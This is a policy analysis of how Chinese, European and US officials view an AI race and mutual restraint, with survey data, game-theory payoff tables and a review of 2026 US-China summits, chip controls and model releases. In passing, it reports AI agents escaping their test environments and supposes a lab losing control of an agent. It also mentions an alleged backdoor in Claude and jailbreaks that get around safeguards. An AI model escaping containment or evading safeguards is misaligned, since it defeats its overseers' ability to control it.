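Specialist journals give a better idea than official plans of what worries the people who advise China's leaders, because plans set out what leaders want others to do. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines every article in CNKI, China's largest academic database, with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. The search produced 140 articles from 1988 to 2022, totalling more than 800,000 Chinese characters. Most of the writers were military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. The researchers reviewed each article and used text-analysis software to count words and find which ones appeared next to "USA".

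Ninety of the 140 articles mentioned the United States, which came up more often than all other countries combined. Interest in the subject was low before 2015 and grew quickly after two events. One was the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy of late 2014, which many Chinese authors saw as an effort to use AI to keep America's military lead over China and Russia. The other was the 2016 victory of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo was a civilian project, but the most cited article in the sample examined its military potential.

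The articles express far more anxiety than triumph. Wang Li, of a state-owned electronics company, wrote that "being backward means being under the control of others". Hu Xiaofeng, of the military's National Defence University, thought China could recover from falling behind in mechanisation but perhaps not in AI, "because war may not give you time to catch up". Some authors placed China behind Israel and Russia in practical applications. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that adopting AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", but few others agreed.

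These fears make S very low, much as American talk of losing everything does, so even an author whose first choice is for both armies to hold back would advise China to race. The articles therefore answer the second question with a clear yes. Authors who copy American ideas and fear American plans also seem to expect the United States to keep racing.

The study's main finding is that the United States is central to this discussion, but it also notes that the authors it covers focused on catching up with the Americans, not on overtaking them. This does not show that they would be content with parity and so would not exploit American restraint, because a country that is behind has to catch up before it can overtake, whatever it wants in the end. The State Council had already made world leadership a goal in 2017. The mood has also changed since the sample ended. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies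 push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the researcher Meicen Sun says that science policymakers were still thinking about catching up five years ago, and many researchers see confidence in the latest plan. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the same plan prioritises the army's shift to "intelligentised" warfare.

The sample is also limited because people who write about military AI tend to believe in it, and because the search covered only titles and open publications. Counts of mentions of America do not distinguish admiration from fear, although the quotations show both. The sampled writers do not speak for the armed forces. The study is good evidence of what one community of advisers worried about up to 2022, and of how they saw an American programme meant to strengthen deterrence.

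### Students at two leading universities

In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University about AI (*Survey*, 2024). They recruited through online forums open only to each university's students and paid each respondent between 3 and 20 yuan. Many graduates of these universities will be influential, but the respondents held no office.

In the survey's most quoted result, 60.7% of respondents disagreed with the statement "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", while 25.7% agreed and the rest were neutral or unsure. This is consistent with an assurance game but does not establish one. A student could disagree because they think cooperation is necessary, or because they think AI will be unsafe either way. The result also does not show whether students who think cooperation is necessary would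 want China to exploit American cooperation.

Corvino and Li also asked a question closer to the comparison between R and P: whether students would support a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems. About 43% were against it and 35% in favour. When the polling company YouGov asked Americans a similar question, 58% to 61% were in favour. Of the students, 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, and 17% agreed that it could threaten the human race. Many of them apparently wanted to cooperate on safety without slowing down, as the Foreign Ministry does.

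Some of these differences come from how the questions were worded. In a separate Chinese survey by the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing, 27% supported a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, under 6% supported a pause in all research on large models, and 91% supported compulsory ethics and safety rules for models used in social services.

The cooperation result is also the most exposed to political pressure. Respondents gave their WeChat IDs to get paid, and Corvino and Li acknowledge that support for cooperation matches the government's position. Answers to the pause question may be more reliable, since Beijing had no equally familiar slogan on it. The survey shows that young, educated Chinese people were not especially afraid of AI in 2024, but not how those in power rank the outcomes. Two years of rapid progress may also have changed the students' views.

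### Mistrust as Tsinghua's scholars describe it

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy is closer to policymaking. Since October 2019 it has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution. Its deputy director, Xiao Qian, has written several essays on why shared fears have led to so little cooperation.

*Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao 2026) argues that the United States and China understand the risks of AI well enough, but neither is confident that the other will "act with relative restraint and responsibility". Each weighs any proposal by asking, "Does it advantage the other side?" Washington sees China's progress as a challenge to the American system, and China sees American talk of security as a cover for containing it. Xiao cites the political theorist John Herz's idea of a security dilemma, in which countries that stop cooperating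 out of fear make everyone less secure. This is close to an assurance game with too little trust, and it shares the perceptual dilemma's suspicion on both sides.

Xiao also writes that Western security policy treats trust as something rules and transparency can build gradually, while Chinese diplomats more often regard it as a condition for cooperating at all. When trust is low, they tend to think formal cooperation on sensitive technology is too risky to be worthwhile. Katzke and Futerman's hope that even imperfect inspections could make restraint safe fits the Western view. A Chinese official who sees trust as a precondition might regard the same inspections as a way for Americans to learn China's weaknesses. If Xiao is right, refusing inspections is weaker evidence of bad intentions than Americans are likely to think.

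By September the mistrust was affecting decisions. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) lists the exchanges that followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model close to the American frontier. Americans suspected that Chinese companies had copied their models, and Bessent raised the idea of sanctions. China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism". China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using it. Each side could describe its own steps as precautions. *Beyond the AI Race*, also by Xiao, argues that talk of a race adds to the mistrust because it leads officials to see even defensive measures as attacks. Xiao also worries that governments could mistake a malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, which is a misperception in Acemoglu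 and Wolitzky's sense.

Xiao puts most of the responsibility on Washington, and doesn't ask whether China would take advantage if America held back. So the essays are better evidence of the ranking Chinese experts attribute to the United States than of China's own. But Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing an agenda for the official AI dialogue that Xi and Trump agreed on in May, which left Washington to shape most of it. An essay that only repeated the government's line would probably have left this out.

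Another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, Qi Haotian, describes a harsher game. Qi writes that neither side will make concessions on military AI on its own initiative, and calls this "a classic zero-sum dynamic". Yet Qi also warns that the two countries could "win the race but lose security", which is impossible in a zero-sum game because the two sides can't both lose. The warning fits a prisoner's dilemma better. Qi also says the problem is worse than a security dilemma, because both countries want to use AI to shift the balance in their favour, not only to preserve it. In this report's terms, both rank T above R. Xiao proposes reducing fear, but on Qi's account each side would still be tempted to race without it.

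### Is the talk of cooperation for foreign ears?

American sceptics can point to the contrast between the two sets of texts. Thirteen days after Xi told foreign guests in Shanghai that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation", the Politburo met to discuss the economy. It stressed domestic demand, and its main points on AI were deepening the AI+ campaign and developing a "smart economy", according to Jiemian News's *中共中央政治局：深入实施“人工智能+”行动，发展智能经济新形态* (2026). Offering training places and weather warnings gives up much less than surrendering a lead would, so it is weak evidence of commitment. A government that badly wanted limits on AI would probably have written an agenda for talks about them. In October Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang invited a group of foreign executives and academics, led by Apple's Tim Cook, to support WAICO, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses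 AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). He was courting investors as well as discussing governance.

The sceptics' case is weaker on safety. Chinese planners wrote early warning, emergency response and security assessments into a national plan whose main readers are Chinese officials, and Premier Li Qiang's 2026 work report was the first to include AI governance. If Bessent is right that China talks only because it is behind, its interest should fade as the gap closes. So far it has not. The Foreign Ministry asked for human control and equal access in 2023, and Xi asked for the same in 2026, when Chinese planners were more confident. But China still trails, so Bessent's theory has not been fully tested.

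China can sincerely want cooperation that also serves its interests. A country that is behind gains from rules that give it access to technology and a say in standards, and terrorists with powerful models would endanger it too. Beijing probably means what it says about misuse, accidents and access. But neither the 2023 initiative nor Xi's four proposals in Shanghai offers to slow down if America does, so it is unclear whether China would, even if all its statements are sincere.

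Beijing's public position therefore resembles Bessent's in November, because both governments want to manage shared risks and neither has proposed to develop AI more slowly. They differ over who should set the terms. Bessent wants to negotiate while the US is ahead and to spread American practices, whereas Xi wants the leading country to stop citing its own security as a reason to withhold technology from others.

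## What European officials say

Europe will probably have to accept whatever terms the United States or China sets for AI. Models of the AI race usually leave Europe out, and its officials describe three different contests: catching up with the United States and China, avoiding dependence on either, and writing rules for everyone's AI. Most of the evidence comes from the European Commission, the executive body of the 27-country European Union (EU), and its president, Ursula von der Leyen. France, Germany and Britain, which is no longer in the EU, also have their own ambitions.

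### Catching up

In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, given in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen (2025) rejected the idea that Europe was late to the race, saying that the frontier kept moving and global leadership was "still up for grabs". But she wanted Europe to focus on adopting AI in industry and public services rather than chase other countries' strengths. She also announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, of which investors and companies had already pledged €150 billion.

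In her speech, she answered the second of the four questions, since she wanted Europe to speed up while others were racing. She said Europe had "everything to gain" from AI but did not compare an open race with a joint slowdown, which leaves the first and third questions open.

Two months later, the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) set a more ambitious goal, for the EU to lead in developing AI as well as using it. The Commission expected the next generation of models to bring a leap towards AGI. To train them, it proposed up to five "gigafactories", data centres with more than 100,000 advanced processors each. The best public supercomputers in its existing programme had up to 25,000. China first included AGI in a major national plan eleven months later. But the Commission hoped to raise only €20 billion for the gigafactories, far less than Microsoft alone spent on AI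 in 2025. For both the EU and China, mentioning AGI is weak evidence of a sprint towards it.

By September 2026 von der Leyen had lowered the goal. "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology," she told the European Parliament in her State of the Union address, arguing that Europe could still draw the greatest value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025, when she described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. Her new position differs clearly from the Action Plan, but less from the Paris speech, where she had already put adoption first.

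In September von der Leyen came close to saying that Europe could accept second place. If Europe can get most of the value from models that others build, then restraining while the leaders race (S) may be no worse for it than racing too (P), at least at the frontier. Europe would then see a game of chicken if it would race while the leaders held back, and harmony if it would not. American and Chinese officials rank S below P. A simpler explanation of von der Leyen's remark is that a politician whose region is unlikely to lead has reason to play down the value of leading.

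The urgency returned two months later, when the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, gave Europe a year to a year and a half, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). HuffPost Greece (2026) reported that the plan he presented with von der Leyen on 30 November had ten measures, six priority sectors, and proposals to reform taxation and the welfare state. These are mostly ways to spread AI through the economy. They are consistent with the September speech, because a country can adopt AI quickly without building the strongest models. Chan describes Beijing's priorities similarly.

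### Depending on neither power

In the Action Plan, the Commission acknowledged that the EU had less data centre capacity than the United States or China and relied heavily on infrastructure that others controlled. It thought too much dependence might bring "economic security risks". Six months later, in its *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), it warned that other countries could use Europe's dependence as a weapon. It proposed competitions to develop open frontier models, with free time on public supercomputers for the winners, and wanted some models to be "sovereign", meaning under European control. Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president, added a "Buy European AI" preference for public purchasing, according to Open Future's *The European Commission presents the "Apply AI" Strategy* (2025).

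Independence was a theme of von der Leyen's last two annual addresses. In *State of the Union 2025 Address*, von der Leyen (2025) spoke of a fight for "a free and independent Europe". In *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) warned of "dangerous dependencies" and gave China as the example, because it supplies more than 80% of many of the critical raw materials that Europe uses. She also took pride in Europe's support for Greenland, which Trump had threatened to take over. Officials who distrust both the US and China can't solve the problem of dependence by choosing the friendlier supplier.

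British officials expressed a similar worry before either speech. An action plan written for the government in January 2025 called for Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker".

This fear lowers S, but it supports a more limited race than Bessent's fear of losing everything. An official who wants a spare supplier needs only a European model good enough to fall back on, while one who wants to lead has to keep going as long as a rival does. The first official could therefore accept a cap on the most powerful models, as long as European labs were free to build up to it.

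How good a fallback has to be is disputed. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that Europe needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep its advantages in applied AI, but does not need to win the race to build ever larger models. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe said in the same article that the EU had taken digital sovereignty more seriously since 2025 but had not reduced its dependence in practice.

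In defence, Europe's main rival is Russia, not the US or China. The Commission expects that frontier models could bring "strategic and military superiority", and it plans AI-enabled surveillance and command systems to support its defence projects on the eastern flank, which faces Russia. A model of the US-China race omits this rivalry, which would continue even if the US and China slowed AI development together.

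Public opinion shows the same concern. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, including Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. Europeans who distrusted Russia were more likely to support military AI. Respondents who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, although Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that some people may see risky technology as a strategic necessity, much as some American officials treat danger as a reason to stay ahead. But the survey covered the general public rather than policymakers, and its correlations don't show that one attitude causes another.

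### Pacing other people's models

In the September 2026 address, von der Leyen also clearly supported slowing part of the race for the first time. She warned that advanced models could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and mentioned AI agents that had escaped their test environments. She noted that the heads of the leading companies wanted to slow work on models that improve themselves. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said.

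Von der Leyen promised to invite the main labs to discuss how Europe could "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). She also offered to work more closely on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, including on model testing, verification and early warning of dangers, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

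This is good evidence that von der Leyen prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race (R above P), at least for self-improving AI. But restraint would require little sacrifice from Europe, because almost all the labs that would have to slow down are American or Chinese. The pledge also depends on the companies' own efforts. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that von der Leyen had copied the slogan of Anthropic's chief executive "almost wholesale". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the speech's directness but said it lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation, and an answer to what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system was under human control. Euronews expressed doubt about enforcement in the title of its article *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

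The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists the talks on pacing among its pledges, alongside new initiatives for industrial AI in health, transport, farming, manufacturing, defence and space. Together, these pledges would slow the part of AI development that happens mostly outside Europe while speeding up the part that happens within it. When EU leaders met in Dublin in November, they discussed both how to boost Europe's AI industry and how to tackle the risks (Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026)).

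| Text | Race against restrained rivals? | Race against racing rivals? | Prefer mutual restraint? | What about the rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris speech, February 2025 | Not stated | Yes, mainly in adoption | Not stated | Ahead, but within reach |
| Action Plan, April 2025 | Probably | Yes | Not stated | Relying on them is risky |
| Apply AI Strategy, October 2025 | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Could exploit dependence |
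| State of the Union, September 2026 | Not stated | Perhaps not at the frontier | Yes, on self-improving AI | Heads of labs want to slow down |

The last cell describes companies rather than governments. Von der Leyen bases her case for pacing on what the heads of American labs want, which is weak evidence of whether Trump or Xi would let their countries slow down.

Britain's position is harder to classify. Like the United States, it declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit, but its government objected partly that the text did not deal adequately with national security. That is a complaint about weak commitments, which a government that wanted stronger ones could also make.

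### The AI Act as a test

The EU has accepted some limits on AI without waiting for others to do the same. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans certain practices, sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and imposes stricter requirements on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package that would postpone many of the high-risk rules by up to 16 months.

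The arguments for delay could show how officials rank the outcomes. Officials who would accept the rules if America and China had them too are afraid of restraining themselves alone (S), while those who would still oppose them think the rules are bad in themselves and, for this kind of limit, prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, a ranking that Vance's argument also implied.

The Commission mostly gave a third reason, that the rules were not ready. In April 2025 it said the Act's success would depend on how workable the rules were and asked companies where uncertainty was holding them back. By October it had concluded that uncertainty and a lack of guidance were the biggest obstacles to applying the law. Many member states had not set up the authorities responsible for it. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had similarly objected in June that the Act would take effect before common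 standards existed. Someone with this view would want a delay even if Europe had no rivals, and could support the rules once they were ready, so the argument is not evidence for either ranking.

Fear of S is easier to see in the position of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. He said at the Paris summit that Europe had to simplify its rules and get back in step with the rest of the world, a reason that depends on what other countries do. In November 2025, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, France and Germany jointly asked for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. The setting suggests concern about falling behind, but the two governments may also have thought the law was badly prepared, and the request does not show which concern mattered more.

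Von der Leyen has also argued that the commercial benefits of some restraint make up for its costs. In Paris she said that safety "is in the interest of business", and the Commission later called the Act's safety requirements a selling point for European companies. If customers prefer safer products, a country gains by adopting some rules even if other countries don't. Clark suggested this to Congress, using the example of seat belts. Von der Leyen weakened her argument by promising, almost immediately, to cut red tape.

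Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, gave Soares and Jahangir a different explanation for the delay. He said the Commission had teamed up with the technology industry to deregulate, and found it ironic that von der Leyen still praised guardrails. If lobbying explains the delay, the reasons officials gave are weak evidence of what they believe. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the proposed delay mainly concerned particular uses of AI, while the duties on general-purpose models already applied by October 2025. An official could want looser rules for AI in hospitals and factories and also want slower development of the most advanced models.

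### Why a middle power would ask others to stop

A third player changes the incentives. Suppose two leaders, A and B, and Europe each choose whether to race or restrain. Each leader that races does 10 units of harm to each of the three players, including itself, through accidents and misuse. If only one leader races, it gains 8 from its lead and the other leader loses a further 20. If Europe races, it does only 1 unit of harm to each player, because its labs are smaller, and it gains 3 in growth and independence.

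| The leaders' choices | Payoffs to A and B if Europe restrains | Europe's payoff if it restrains | Europe's payoff if it races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Only A races | −2, −30 | −10 | −8 |
| Both race | −20, −20 | −20 | −18 |

A and B are in an assurance game. If Europe races, each gets 1 less than the table shows, which does not change their choices. Europe gains 2 by racing whatever they do, but it would gain 20 if both stopped racing. An official in this position can sincerely ask others to limit the pace of frontier AI development while building gigafactories at home.

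Europe has a reason to hold back only if doing so affects what the United States and China do. Suppose those two will either both stop or both race. Europe gives up 2 in payoff by holding back, so holding back is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that they stop by more than 10 percentage points. A European pause seems unlikely to do that, since most of the world's new computing power has gone to those two countries. European rules might have more influence, because American companies must follow them to sell to the EU's 450 million people.

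Two beliefs that European officials express would change these numbers. If relying on the leaders' AI during a race would leave Europe a further 10 units worse off, and racing would avoid that loss, Europe gains 12 by racing while the leaders race, but still only 2 once they stop. On that view, a faster American and Chinese race gives Europe a stronger reason to build its own models, and a pause would remove most of that reason. If von der Leyen is instead right that Europe can benefit without developing frontier AI, racing might bring Europe less than 1 unit of benefit. The harm would then outweigh the benefit, and Europe would do best to restrain itself, whatever the leaders do.

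Europe has little effect on the others partly because it is far behind. If its labs came close to the frontier, A and B would gain less from a pause that left Europe free to continue, and might have to offer it something in return for joining. An official who wants restraint could therefore argue for building first and negotiating later, much as Bessent argues that a lead gives America leverage over Beijing.

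## What governments have done

Officials can promise future limits without giving anything up, so their current actions are a useful check on their statements. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Their governments agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but the US also tightened its chip controls and China kept building its own chip industry. Most of these actions, like heavy investment in AI, would make sense in any of the four games.

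### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. American media reported three AI topics for the summit, according to The Wire China: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had last held such talks two years earlier. Washington issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, although Bessent had spoken during the visit about a protocol on misuse.

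The first talks took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later Xi made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own version of what the leaders had agreed. The American wording below comes from Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

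| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

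The differences in status and date are small and may come from translation. The difference in name is more significant. The White House reported an agreed change of term, but Chinese officials kept writing "AI" in their own text, and Xinhua still used "AI" in November.

Neither version contains a limit on AI development, and none of the eight items on the Chinese list concerns chips. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", so at least one senior American official saw the absence of binding rules as a good thing.

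The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but there is no mention of a military agreement. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails", but that phrase isn't in the Chinese account and Bessent did not use it in the reported interview.

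In May, Beijing announced an agreement that Washington had not announced, and in November Washington announced one that Beijing had not. An analyst who read only one government's statements would have misjudged what both had accepted.

| Subject | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Talks on AI risks | Both governments have announced them |
| Channel for incidents | Both have announced it, without defining an incident |
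| Sharing methods for testing models | Bessent expects it |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent has announced it; Xi spoke of human control in general |
| Crisis communication between the armed forces | Both militaries have agreed to conclude a memorandum, which is not specific to AI |
| Limits on the pace or capability of AI | No agreement |
| Inspections | No agreement |

The details were still missing after Shenzhen. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). On 28 November, Udinmwen noted that neither had explained how the military understanding would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place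 as a separate meeting.

### Why almost anyone would sign

A government with any of the four payoff rankings could want an incident channel. In an assurance game, the channel makes it less likely that a misread accident will destroy trust. In chicken, it offers a way out of a confrontation that neither side could survive. Governments in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock intend to race, but they also want to avoid an accidental war, and the channel does not slow their labs.

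Talks can even help a government that only wants to win. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said that dialogue shows Americans where China is going with AI and where it has succeeded and failed. She added that without such contact the United States could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A Chinese official who read that would have a reason to say little in the talks, even if Beijing wanted an agreement.

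*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. If an American lab lost control of an AI agent and regained it within hours, reporting this to Beijing would reveal what the lab's models can do and how badly it contains them. A government that most wanted to race alone would probably keep quiet, while one trying to build trust might accept the embarrassment. A warning about terrorists using a stolen model would be much less embarrassing. The first alert, and whether it concerns the sender's own mistake, will therefore be better evidence of the sender's intentions than the agreement to send alerts.

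The military understanding would also be hard to verify. Bessent gave two versions of it. In the broader one, humans take part in any military decision that AI makes, which could rule out defensive systems that have to fire within seconds. In the narrower one, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which is probably how both armed forces work already. Nobody watching a strike from outside could tell whether a person had approved it, so a government that planned to cheat could sign either version. If Beijing confirms the understanding, it will go further than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons.

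### Chips

The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened its chip controls. In 2025 it let Nvidia resume selling a weaker chip to China. By November 2026 Chinese companies could buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, with a licence, and Bessent said this was still the upper limit. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted China's access further. The new measures also covered data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power.

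Chip controls, like other attempts to hold China back, are consistent with all four games. A government with the assurance ranking and little trust has a particular reason to want them, because its worst outcome is to stop while the rival catches up, and a rival with fewer chips catches up more slowly. Suppose R, T and P are 4, 3 and 2, and the controls raise S from −5 to 0. The trust threshold then falls from 88% to 67%, so a government that is 80% sure its rival will hold back would hold back too instead of racing.

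The Trump administration has shown little interest in such a joint slowdown, though. In November Bessent gave a different reason for keeping the lead, calling it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This counts somewhat against the assurance reading, but not decisively, because 80% is much more trust than most American officials express.

The loosening is harder to explain than the tightening. An official who believed that nothing would matter if China won should refuse to sell it any useful chip, unless he also believed, as Krishnan does, that sales hold back Huawei. An official who saw AI mainly as a contest for customers could readily support the sales. The licences suggest that some officials think second place would be less disastrous than Bessent's strongest language implies, but they do not indicate what those officials would do if China showed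 restraint.

An exchange of chips for restraint would be much more revealing. If Washington offered to relax its controls in return for limits on Chinese AI development that inspectors could check, and accepted similar limits itself, it almost certainly would not have the deadlock ranking. After the May summit, scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai expected the AI talks to lean toward trade and to make practical progress on export controls and model governance. Washington has since tightened the controls, and the September agreement does not link them to anything.

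China's response may be better evidence of how it expects the AI competition to unfold than of where it ranks. Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as Chinese companies, which he thought were "probably many years behind", tried to build their own range of chips. If Beijing believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world within two or three years, it would probably want every good chip it could get, even from a supplier that might later cut it off. Passing up H200s to help domestic manufacturers makes more sense for a government that expects a long contest. This fits Chan's view that Beijing cares more about adoption than about a sprint to AGI.

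But Bessent has a stake in this account, since weak demand makes the licences look harmless. Chinese companies may also have ordered little because they could rent better chips abroad or buy smuggled ones, or because they disliked the terms of the licences. The November restrictions made renting harder, which partly tests the rental explanation. If H200 orders now rise, Chinese companies were probably avoiding the chip because they could rent better ones, not because Beijing was patient.

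China's drive to make its own chips is consistent with all four games. Any government whose rival can cut off its chip supply has a reason to find another source, whether it wants to win, match the leader or negotiate from a safer position. Even a government that hoped for a pause would want to be able to resume development if the pause collapsed.

### Model releases

Companies make most decisions about releasing models, so a release is weak evidence of what a government wants. A lab that withholds a model is not necessarily showing restraint, because it can still use the model to build the next one.

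The US government has intervened in at least one important model release. Around the middle of the year, it used export control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Asia Society. Officials feared that adversaries could use jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The order cost Anthropic sales and may have pushed foreign buyers towards Chinese open-source models, which the United States cannot withdraw. An administration interested only in market share would not have issued it. But the order did not limit how fast Anthropic could develop its next model, so it is consistent with wanting to keep racing.

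Beijing has let Chinese companies publish powerful models that anyone can download, including Americans. A government that expected a secret lead to bring it lasting dominance would probably stop them. For now, though, China gives up little by publishing, because American labs are ahead and free models attract users around the world. If Chinese labs took the lead and Beijing still let them publish, that would be much stronger evidence that it was not trying to win alone. If Beijing stopped them from publishing at that point, that would support Bessent's claim that China is cooperative only while it is behind.

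### Trade, elections and missing staff

The US and Chinese governments had reasons unrelated to AI for agreeing to AI talks. At the May summit, China committed to buying American soybeans, energy and aircraft, according to Asia Times (2026). In September China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, as ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported, and the two countries arranged lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. They also extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. A government that wanted these deals had little reason to strain relations by refusing to talk about AI.

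Trump's party had lost heavily in the midterm elections before he met Xi in Shenzhen. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought more farm exports could help Trump politically in agricultural states, and that agreements on easy subjects could build trust for harder ones such as AI and chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi was hosting a summit of Pacific leaders and could use the meeting to show that Beijing could work with Washington. These political motives do not depend on how either leader ranks the outcomes of an AI race.

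Domestic politics may also have influenced the chip restrictions. They came amid a scandal in which Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a Chinese national accused of spying. An administration under pressure to look tough on Nvidia might have tightened the rules whatever it believed about the payoffs of AI competition. Bessent had openly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Lutnick over chip restrictions, but after Shenzhen he played this down and said all officials were following Trump's instructions. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new restrictions among the strains on relations, along with the unfinished tariff deal and the changed politics in Washington.

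The two governments have also given the AI talks to their trade negotiators, who already met often. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in 2024, and Beijing seemed to see the talks as one way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks. Now that trade officials run the talks on both sides, it is harder to tell whether a concession reflects a government's view of AI or was made in exchange for something else.

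A shortage of qualified staff may also explain the lack of limits. Asia Society argues that in both countries the people who know how to test advanced models lack authority. In the United States, most of the expertise is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that evaluates models only under voluntary arrangements with the labs. In April the White House removed the center's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations. China also has no evaluator with clear authority. Even if both governments wanted a limit, they would struggle to agree on what to measure, and Asia Society expects the process to take at least one or two years.

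This makes the absence of limits weaker evidence that governments lack interest in them. It is still some evidence, because governments choose what to staff, and an administration eager to exchange tests with China would have been unlikely to disrupt its own testing body. But the administration's quarrel with Anthropic is an equally plausible explanation for the disruption.

### How far the acts should move an analyst

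Bayes' rule shows how weak most of this evidence is. Suppose an analyst initially gives each of the four rankings a 25% probability of being the government's. In each cell of the table, the first number is an invented estimate of the probability that a government with that ranking would act this way. The second is the probability the analyst should give that ranking after seeing the act.

| Act | Assurance | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
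|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to an incident channel | 90% → 28% | 90% → 28% | 80% → 25% | 60% → 19% |
| Tightens chip controls | 60% → 21% | 60% → 21% | 80% → 29% | 80% → 29% |
| Does not open its data centres to inspectors first | 70% → 20% | 90% → 25% | 95% → 27% | 99% → 28% |
| Opens its data centres to inspectors first | 30% → 65% | 10% → 22% | 5% → 11% | 1% → 2% |

The first three rows describe what the United States did in 2026. An analyst who gave each of the four rankings a 25% probability in January, then combined these rows as independent evidence, would end up with 31% for the prisoner's dilemma, 25% for chicken, 24% for deadlock and 19% for assurance. The year's summits and chip rules would have changed the analyst's estimates very little.

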